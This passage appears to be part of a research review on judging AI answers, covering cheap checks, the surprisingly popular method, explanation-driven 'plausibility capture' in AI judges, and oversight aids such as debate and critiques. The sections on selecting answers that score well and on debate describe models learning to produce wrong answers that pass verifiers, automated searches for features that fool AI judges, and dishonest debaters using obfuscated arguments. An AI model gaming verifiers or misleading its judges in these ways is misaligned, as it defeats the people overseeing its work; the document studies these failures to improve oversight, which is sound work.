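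A verifier that rejects many wrong answers may be rejecting everything. Kawada and Kellis had twelve models check solutions to logic problems in which a set of true-or-false values has to satisfy a list of conditions. When asked for a one-word verdict, Llama-3.1-8B rejected none of the invalid solutions, and Ministral-3B rejected 99.7% of them. But ten of the twelve models scored at chance on a measure that gives equal weight to valid and invalid solutions.

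### What a check costs and what it reveals

The time a judge expects to spend checking an answer depends mostly on its length, subject and form. Before checking, a proof with a fatal error looks like as much work as a sound proof of the same length. If a source makes more mistakes in long answers than in short ones, length is evidence about whether an answer is right, but only for answers from that source. Once checking begins, the judge learns from not having found an error, and the time spent matters only because a longer check is more likely to find an error if there is one.

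Kawada and Kellis use the sum 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. Suppose a calculator gives 137. A judge can work out just the last digit (4 × 8 + 5 = 37, so it must be 7), and 137 passes. Checking 138 the same way would have taken the same effort, and it would have failed. Casting out nines, another old trick, compares remainders after division by nine and takes about as little work. It rejects 137, which leaves a remainder of 2 when the correct answer leaves 1, but it would pass 136.

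Kawada and Kellis call such checks certificates. Every correct answer passes a certificate, so an answer that fails is wrong. A pass is stronger evidence that an answer is right when fewer of the source's wrong answers also pass. The table is for a source that is right 80% of the time.

| Wrong answers with the right last digit | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability that the answer is correct after a pass |
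|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 98% |
| 50% | 2 | 89% |
| 100% | 1 | 80% |

The judge does the same work in every row. If a source makes random slips, about a tenth of its wrong answers will have the right last digit by luck and pass the check. If its mistakes come from carrying the wrong number of tens, all of its wrong answers will pass.

Kawada and Kellis list the cheap check available in each kind of problem they studied, along with the wrong answers that it cannot reject. These are some of them:

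| Problem | Check | Cost | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | The result falls in a plausible range | One comparison | Every wrong value in the range |
| Physical systems | The result has the right sign | One comparison | Every wrong value with that sign |
| Linear equations | The solution fits the equations | One substitution | None, if there is only one solution |
| Logic problems | The solution meets every condition | Grows with the number of conditions | None |
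| DNA strand matching | The strand has the right length and letters | Grows with the length of the strand | The right letters in the wrong order |

The last two checks take about the same amount of work for inputs of similar size, but only one settles the question. A judge choosing between checks should therefore ask which of the source's likely mistakes each one would catch before comparing how much work they take.

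A judge must also act on the result of a check, and the models in this study often did not. In one task, they judged whether a solution to a logic problem was valid and could reason through it before answering. Eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of the invalid solutions. In a separate task, they had to solve the problem themselves and were given the same invalid solution as a suggestion. They adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected in the first task. Qwen3-32B adopted all the invalid solutions, although it had rejected every one in the first task.

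The two tasks used separate prompts, so a model that adopted a solution may never have repeated the check. In a typical trial on physics and molecular biology problems, ten of the twelve models used at most 33 of the 4,096 tokens they were allowed for working. One exception was Gemma-4-31B, which adopted 45% of wrong suggestions in the third of its trials with the least working and 21% in the third with the most. The result is about models, and a person who had just found a violated condition would presumably not go on to submit the solution. But the maze studies found that people also skip checks they could do when checking is laborious.

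### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Prelec and colleagues propose a method that uses many judges and doesn't require anyone to check the answers. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call "surprisingly popular". It relies on the fact that people who know the correct answer often also know that others will get it wrong.

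They illustrate it with idealised versions of two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. In both, two thirds of people say yes. Everyone knows how many people would say yes if the claim were true and how many would if it were false, but not whether it is true.

For Philadelphia, 20 in 21 people would say yes if the claim were true and 14 in 21 if it were false, and the starting odds are 7 to 5 that it is true. By Bayes' rule, someone who says yes should think it true with probability

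(7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 14/21) = 2/3

This person should then predict that 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 14/21 = 6/7, or 86%, of people will say yes. For Columbia, two thirds would say yes if the claim were true and one sixth if it were false, and the starting odds are 2 to 1 against the claim. The same steps give the other figures.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
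| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Share of yes answers predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes answers predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are the same for both questions, but the correct answers differ, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both right; the predictions provide the information needed to tell the questions apart.

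With real people, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote across 490 judgements about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 48% fewer errors on the state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, partly because most predictions about general knowledge were close to an even split and so could rarely overturn the majority. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

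The majority was wrong on many of these questions, so the method had many errors to correct. The capitals quiz asked about the largest city in each state, which is often not the capital, and the researchers chose the general-knowledge questions so that the majority would get about half of them wrong. The method can improve less on questions that most people answer correctly.

The art study is the closest to the problem of unfamiliar answers because its judges avoid a verdict that is unusual. Expensive works are rare, so judges hesitate to call a work expensive, and majority voting makes this worse. An average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect reduced the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about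 25%.

Evidence from forecasting is less settled. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* reported that the method beat every alternative at predicting American football results. In a later *Corrigendum*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi acknowledged a coding error that had affected the method's accuracy figures for the most knowledgeable participants, so the original claim is in doubt.

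The method fails when no informed minority exists. Suppose 100 people judge a proposed proof that none of them can follow, and each has a 10% chance of accepting it whether or not it is correct. If they all know this, they predict 10 acceptances. The actual number will typically vary by about three either way, so the method's answer will be "correct" if 13 people happen to accept the proof and "wrong" if 7 do. If every commentator had called move 37 a mistake, "good move" could not have been surprisingly popular either. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have, which may be incomplete or misleading.

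It also assumes that people answer honestly, as *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out. Someone who wants an answer to win can predict low support for it, which makes its actual support look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with payments that reward honest answers and accurate predictions.

### Explanations that make every answer easier to accept

Asking for an explanation might help separate correct answers from wrong ones if correct answers were easier to explain. However, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that a fluent writer can make both seem well supported. All the judges it tested were AI models, 14 in total, evaluating answers to questions about images, so the results are not evidence about how people judge.

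The main test used 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to describe things that are not there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly, and wrote explanations to support its answers. For each question, the judges saw the image and the same answer, with or without an explanation.

| Shown with the answer | False acceptance | False rejection |
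|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 12.6% |

When the judges saw an explanation, they accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Criterion c (their threshold for accepting an answer) fell by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, while d′ (their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones) showed no clear change. Cai and colleagues call this plausibility capture. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed an increase of about 13 points in false acceptance.

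The effect of an explanation depended on its content. Generic text that looked like an explanation but contained nothing about the answer made the judges very slightly stricter, and explanations taken from other questions made them much stricter. Plain justifications worked just as well as persuasive rhetoric. Even on easier questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time by themselves, persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

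Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Luna also rejected fewer correct answers, so the explanations helped it tell right from wrong, although it showed plausibility capture on a second set of questions. Plausibility capture was largest in the smaller open models. Many of the judges were weak even without explanations, accepting more than half of the wrong answers.

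An explanation that the writer chooses mostly fails the likelihood-ratio test for these judges. It makes them more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, by similar amounts, so their acceptance is no better evidence that an answer is correct. People may respond differently, since explanations did not consistently change either d′ or c in Berger and colleagues' data.

### Selecting answers that score well

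A measure that separates right answers from wrong ones can stop doing so once people use it to select answers or to train the system that writes them. Suppose a verifier passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Correct answers are then 4.5 times as likely to pass as wrong ones, so if 80% of all answers are correct, about 95% of those that pass are correct. Now suppose the source can write several answers to each question and submits the first that passes. Assume for simplicity that its attempts are all right on 80% of questions and all wrong on the rest, and that the verifier judges each attempt independently.

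| Attempts allowed | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Probability that a passing answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 95% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 49% | 89% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 89% | 82% |

With ten attempts, a pass is almost no evidence that an answer is right, even though the verifier judges each answer as well as before. Training can have the same effect with fewer attempts, because the model learns which wrong answers pass. The sneaky provers in OpenAI's experiment learned to produce such answers deliberately, and the reversed rewards described earlier would teach a model to produce them without being instructed to.

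*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for features that lead AI judges to choose the wrong response. The system rewrites the worse of two responses to give it some feature, such as greater length, while trying to keep it worse, then tests whether the judge makes more errors. It also prompts the judge to explain its mistakes and searches those explanations for new features to test. Across seven judges, it found between 14 and 48 features per judge that raised the error rate, by 6.9 percentage points on average.

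The judges' error rate rose most, by 11.1 points, in mathematics, where they had originally made the fewest mistakes. Some of the features may be flukes, because the system kept any that raised the error rate at all and measured the average rise on the same questions. The search only rewrote responses and did not train a model to exploit the judges.

Some judges overvalued new or unusual information, the opposite of the fault that makes people reject correct but unfamiliar answers. A developer who tried to offset those rejections by giving strange answers extra credit would create another measure to exploit, because a model can easily produce strange answers that are wrong.

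Checks differ in how well they withstand a source that learns to pass them. A source that knows the judge will check the last digit can learn to get only that digit right. If the judge sees the answer first and then picks at random between checking the last digit and casting out nines, a wrong answer is sure to pass only if it is off by a multiple of 90. No wrong answer passes a complete check, such as substituting a solution into every equation.

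### An experiment that crosses correctness with familiarity

To find out which measures separate right answers from wrong ones, researchers would need four kinds of answers: familiar and correct, familiar and wrong, unfamiliar and correct, and unfamiliar and wrong. Pairs of similar puzzles can supply them. In the usual Monty Hall problem, 2/3 is correct and 1/2 is wrong, but the reverse is true with the random host described earlier.

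| Puzzle | "Switching wins with probability 1/2" | "Switching wins with probability 2/3" |
|---|---|---|
| The host knows where the car is | Familiar, wrong | Unfamiliar, correct |
| The host opens a door at random | Familiar, correct | Unfamiliar, wrong |

Both rows use the same two sentences, so judges cannot tell from wording or length which is correct. Many people now know the Monty Hall problem, so the researchers would have to write new puzzles with the same structure. A separate group would rate how expected each answer was, and the researchers would keep only pairs whose unfamiliar answers got similar ratings. Half of the familiar answers and half of the unfamiliar ones should be correct, so that judges cannot identify correct answers by familiarity alone.

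Each judge would see one puzzle from a pair and one answer to it. Some judges would rate how surprising the answer is, some would try to explain it while the researchers recorded the time and number of attempts, and others would estimate how long it would take to check. These groups would be separate because trying to explain an answer may change how surprising it seems. Every judge would then accept or reject the answer and predict how many others would accept it. The researchers would also compute surprisal and verifier scores from several models. A last group of judges would have time for one partial check.

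The main result for each measure would be its AUC on the unfamiliar answers only. With 100 correct and 100 wrong unfamiliar answers, a measure unrelated to correctness would have an AUC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of such experiments. Adding judges would not make up for having fewer answers, because the question is whether a measure works on new answers.

| Measure | Result in its favour | Result against it |
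|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Wrong unfamiliar answers surprise judges more than correct ones | Both surprise them equally |
| Time or attempts to explain | Judges explain correct answers sooner | Judges explain wrong answers as quickly, with false explanations |
| Surprisal | Correct answers are more probable than equally unfamiliar wrong ones | It follows the familiarity ratings and nothing else |
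| Verifier's score | Correct answers score higher, even against the verifier's own typical mistakes | The difference vanishes on those mistakes |
| Expected checking time | Judges expect different times for correct and wrong answers | Their estimates depend only on the puzzle |
| Partial check | Wrong answers fail it much more often | Most wrong answers pass |
| Surprisingly popular answer | It beats majority vote when the majority is wrong | It picks wrong unfamiliar answers as often as correct ones |

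A second round would test whether each measure still separates right answers from wrong ones when the wrong answers are selected to score well on it. For each puzzle, the researchers would generate ten wrong answers as unfamiliar as the correct one and keep the one that scored best on the measure under test. If the AUC fell from 0.8 to 0.5, which is chance, developers could still use the measure to check answers from a source that had never been trained on it, but not as a reward in training.

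The studies of AI advice did not vary familiarity while holding correctness fixed, so data on judges' own decisions would fill a gap. If d′ (how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones) were the same for familiar and unfamiliar answers, but c (how strict they are) were higher for unfamiliar ones, judges would be rejecting some correct answers because they were too strict, and a lower threshold could recover some of these. If d′ were close to zero for unfamiliar answers, changing the threshold would only trade false rejections for false acceptances, and judges would need more information.

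## Methods that help judges

An aid meant to help people judge an AI's answers may only make them more trusting, and a single accuracy figure can hide this. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of an AI's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and then tries two aids.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Accuracy if the AI is right 75% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 25% of the time |
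|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| Aid A | 75% | 45% | 0.80 | 70% | 60% |
| Aid B | 70% | 25% | 1.20 | 71% | 74% |

Suppose aid A makes judges more willing to accept any answer, while aid B helps them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. When the AI is usually right, aid A looks nearly as good as aid B. On questions that the AI usually gets wrong, aid A makes their judgments worse. To test an aid fairly, researchers should therefore report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

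Pooling independent judgements and the surprisingly popular method avoid some of the difficulty of judging unfamiliar answers by combining many verdicts, while legibility training and formal proof do so by changing the answer. Other methods help one person judge an answer as it stands.

### Questioning the AI

In Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, people who could question a language model did better on hard questions than either people or the model alone. The researchers thought that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation for part of the gain. People may have answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and taken the model's answer otherwise.

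Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions, and the model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer. Alone, the person scores 47.5% by guessing the rest. If they instead use the model's answers for the questions they don't know, they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%. This beats both the person and the model alone, although the person never evaluates any of the model's answers. The advantage disappears as models improve. If the model is right 99% of the time, and people are right on 95% of the questions they think they know, the strategy scores about 98%, less than the 99% they would get by accepting every answer.

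On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They were most accurate when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The pattern did not appear for questions about long stories that people had no time to finish, whose answers they were unlikely to know already. These results fit the simple strategy but are weak evidence for it, because people probably ask more about harder questions, so longer conversations would go with wrong answers even if cross-examination helped.

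*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, describes an experiment with questions that few people could answer unaided. Each of 192 people got four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 as they liked, and answered again. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both options. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

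| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before talking with the model | 55% |
| People after talking with the model | 69% |
| People after reading both arguments and talking with the model | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

People who only talked with the model did reliably worse than the model. Those who also read both arguments did about as well as the model, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

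The model's direct answer was wrong in one case for each of the 192 people, and 72 of them ended up right. People accepted about 62% of the model's wrong answers, and the overall accuracy implies that they accepted about 82% of its correct ones. That gives a discrimination score (d′) of roughly 0.6 and a response bias (c) of −0.6. With discrimination this weak and a model that is right three times in four, no threshold for accepting answers would raise a judge's accuracy much above 75%.

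When the model's answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not (p < 0.001), and they were not clearly less accurate when it was right. This is the most promising result in the experiment, but the researchers had not planned the comparison. In a planned test, the arguments did not reliably widen the gap between how far people moved towards the model's right answers and how far they moved towards its wrong ones. Overall, the arguments made people move less towards the model. The average shift would take someone from 50% to 74% confidence in its answer, compared with 83% for people who had not read them. Some of the gain on wrong answers may therefore come from people being more cautious rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

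The 72 successes also depended on the model's weaknesses. In 20, the model argued for the correct option during the conversation, though it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In 40 others, people noticed the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several questions. A model that was wrong but consistent would give people far fewer clues to the correct answer.

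### Searching for evidence after seeing the answer

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people time and outside sources. They hired 106 UK freelancers to work through 48 two-option questions from similar fields over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, revised their estimates, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and revised their estimates again. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also got six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

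Participants got 74% of questions right without the research questions and 73% with them, about what they would have scored by copying the model. The online research made them more confident in the model's answers, both right and wrong, though their confidence rose more when the answers were right. The research questions did not reduce the shift towards wrong answers, and they slightly reduced the shift towards correct ones. Specialists who examined the research questions for the wrong answers thought only 39% of these questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

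Several participants said they became surer that the AI was right because they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding nothing justifies only a limited increase in confidence. Suppose a search exposes a wrong answer 20% of the time and never casts doubt on a correct one. A judge who is initially 75% confident in an answer should rise to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), or 79%, after finding nothing. But when the answer is wrong, one search in five exposes the error and should reduce the judge's confidence to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 63%.

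An average rise suggests that people gave too much weight to finding nothing, or treated support for any part of the answer as support for the whole. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Misleading websites could also have contributed, since the model was wrong on only 12 questions. Everyone in the main experiment saw the model's answer before searching, so the results don't show how much of the rise came from having seen it.

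### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested how much of an AI's work a judge should see. Raters decided whether single sentences from the responses of Gemini, Google's AI model, were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Separate groups of about 70 raters saw different parts of this output. The table covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, where its verdict was right 60.5% of the time.

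| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Raters' accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no reliable change) |
| All of these, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Reliably worse |
| All of these, with confidence as well | 84% | Reliably worse |
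| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Like aid A, the full output helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. Quotations without a verdict came closer to aid B. If we count agreement with the AI's verdict as accepting it, d′ rose from about 0.85 to 1.18, while c moved only from −0.14 to −0.23. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may be sound and useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them.

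The finding is fragile, however. This was the only one of the nine forms of assistance that reliably raised overall accuracy on these sentences (p = 0.023), and the result did not recur in a later round. By then, practice had raised unassisted raters' accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing raters the full output with a confidence level made them less accurate than giving them no help.

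### Candidate answers and subtasks

An AI can also offer several answers and let the judge choose. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had little confidence. Raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right and 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. The 5.3-point gain could be due to chance, but with only 122 test questions, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

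Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested similar aids with 416 raters and 3,957 questions, on subjects such as factual claims, deception by AI systems and unsafe plans. In one condition, Anthropic's Sonnet model offered up to three candidate answers in random order, with reasons. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. The table gives the accuracy of the most common answer among three raters. (The figures for questions the model got right follow from others in the paper.)

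| Condition | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 37% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 84% | 21% |
| Unassisted, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 89% | 22% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But with either aid, raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors. In one set of tasks, raters recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Their accuracy on safe plans went up, which shows that they had become more lenient.

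Seeing the right answer among the candidates did not help raters much. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time in one dataset and 16% in another. They did not know which candidate the model had ranked first, so they were not deferring to its ranking. The subtasks also often left raters little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, for example, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers.

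Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so raters in different conditions may have differed in other ways. The assisting models also had no web search, unlike the versions that supplied the comparison answers for two of the datasets.

### Dividing cases between people and AI

People need not judge every case. A system can keep the AI's answer when the AI is confident and ask people about the rest. This changes overall accuracy by

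s × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy)

where s is the share of cases that people judge, and both accuracies are for those cases only. In the Google DeepMind study, people judged 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or 14.6%. A majority of the raters was right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%. The gain was therefore 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 points, which raised accuracy from the AI's 87.7% to 89.3%.

When raters saw quotations, the majority's accuracy on these sentences rose to 84.5% and the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Some of this second gain may come from practice, because Jain and colleagues compared assisted raters from a later round with unassisted raters from the first.

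The two later studies gained little from dividing cases between people and AI. Xu and colleagues raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, but their study was far too small to confirm the difference. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points lower than that of whichever was more accurate, the people or the AI. Dividing cases could have helped much more in principle, since Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, and someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unassisted raters would have been right 78.0% of the time.

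Asking people when the AI's confidence is low works only if its confidence is lower on the cases that people judge better. On Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, the model's confidence had an AUC of about 0.5, which means it was about as good as chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

Dividing decisions by the AI's confidence also treats unfamiliar answers unevenly. If the AI is confident in a strange but correct answer, no person can reject it, but nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes either. If the AI doubts a strange but correct answer, the decision goes to people who may be inclined to reject it.

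### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018 on the theory that refuting a false claim is often easier than verifying a true one, which should give the honest side an advantage.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) in which judges were more accurate with debate than with a single AI or human adviser. But the adviser in those experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time, so judges who trusted it were bound to do badly. An adviser that argues for the answer it thinks is correct is harder to beat, because it is usually right. Recchia and colleagues (2026) say they know of no public test with human judges and a frontier model in which a scalable oversight method beat such an adviser.

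Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate with this kind of adviser, using weak AI models as judges. By Recchia and colleagues' account, debate had no consistent overall advantage. Judges did better with debate when the AI adviser favoured the wrong answer and worse when it favoured the right one, as we would expect if debate mostly makes judges more sceptical.

The Google DeepMind experiment is more recent and used human raters. In its last condition, a one-turn debate, raters saw a complete case for each of two opposite verdicts. They did no better than unassisted raters when the AI's own verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suspect that the raters may have ignored the material. Neither side could reply to the other, so the experiment did not test whether rebuttals expose false claims.

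Rebuttals help only if the honest side can find the flaw. In 2020 Barnes and colleagues described obfuscated arguments, in which a false conclusion rests on a long chain of reasoning and nobody can say where it goes wrong. Suppose an argument has 100 plausible steps, one of them false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false, and a judge who checks five steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the false step.

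A dishonest debater can insist that there is a mistake somewhere in a sound argument, just as an honest debater can about a flawed one. Judges will therefore reject some sound arguments if they always believe this complaint and accept some flawed ones if they always ignore it. Researchers disagree about how often this problem will arise and whether better rules for debate can prevent it.

Debate may also put correct but unfamiliar answers at a disadvantage, because they can be hard to argue for. A debater defending move 37 would have had this trouble. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model that has to defend its guess about the next word in a document. The model may identify the most likely word from patterns it cannot explain, while a less likely word is easier to defend. Training the model to win debates could then teach it to choose the less likely word.

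### Critiques and where the error lies

In one-sided critique, a model lists the faults it finds in an answer, and a person decides whether they are real. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. CriticGPT, a later OpenAI system, criticised computer code. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Its developers also reported that more thorough critiques included more invented problems.

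Pointing out real flaws helps a judge avoid accepting a wrong answer, but a critique can also invent flaws and lead the judge to reject a correct one, so counting the flaws it finds measures only part of its effect. A judge who already finds a correct answer strange may be especially easy to convince that something is wrong with it.

Judges can also reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. Suppose a solution to the Monty Hall problem gives the probability of winning by switching as 3/5, and a judge rejects it because the answer "should be 1/2". An experiment that records only verdicts would count this as a success, but the same judge would reject the correct answer, 2/3, for the same reason. A method that produced many rejections like this would look effective until researchers tested it on correct answers that surprise people.

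Researchers can detect such cases with FindTheFlaws, a group of five datasets containing correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Expert annotations record where an error occurs or what it is, so researchers can check whether a judge found the actual error. The table shows how human experts did on flawed items from parts of the collection.

| Material | Flawed items that experts called flawed | Flawed items whose recorded error they identified |
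|---|---|---|
| Arguments about Python programs | 92% | 60% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences in arguments about surgery | 90% | 85% |
| Sentences in arguments about Lojban | 87% | 87% |

The gap is large for the programming and legal material. An AI model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, so some of the gap may come from differences in wording or from experts noticing a second real problem. AI judges can show a similar gap. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as the leading models tested but was much worse at identifying the errors.

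Assistants that help judges can also reach the right verdict with flawed arguments. GPT-4 correctly argued whether a program worked for 648 programs, but programmers found problems in its arguments for 323 of them. A critique can therefore lead a judge to the right decision while teaching them something false about the program.

### Remedies from psychology

Researchers have tested one remedy on AI advice, which is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. Jain and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that this can reduce over-reliance. But it may increase false rejections, which in the studies of AI advice were most common when people had already settled on a different answer.

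Asking for a probability may commit people less firmly than asking for a verdict. In both experiments by Recchia and colleagues, all participants stated probabilities before they got help from the AI, so the experiments don't show whether doing so made a difference.

An older method is to explicitly consider alternatives, which Lord and colleagues showed in 1984 can reduce confirmation bias. The advice to stop at one or two alternatives comes from the thought-listing experiments described earlier, some of which are in doubt.

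Giving judges alternatives to AI answers has had mixed results. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, arguments for both options helped when the model was wrong. But opposing cases made no reliable difference in the Google DeepMind study, and Shi and colleagues' raters seldom picked the correct alternative. In all of these studies the AI wrote the alternatives, whereas the original remedy requires people to think of their own. Someone who only reads an alternative can dismiss it without asking what would follow if it were true.

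The third remedy is a partial explanation, which gives the judge a useful fact and leaves them to complete the reasoning. In Foster and Keane's experiments, a single helpful sentence made an outcome less surprising. For the Monty Hall problem, a judge could be asked, "If the car is behind door 2, which door must the host open?" The closest tests on AI answers gave judges quotations, in the Google DeepMind study, and research questions, in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment. Both left the judge to draw the conclusion, but neither was meant to explain part of the answer.

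A partial explanation might make an answer seem less strange whether or not the answer is right. Researchers could check this by giving some judges the same hint, "Think about which doors the host could have opened", for both versions of the Monty Hall problem described earlier. If the hint helps judges tell right answers from wrong ones, those who get it should be more likely than the others to accept 2/3 as the answer when the host knows where the car is, but not when he opens a door at random.
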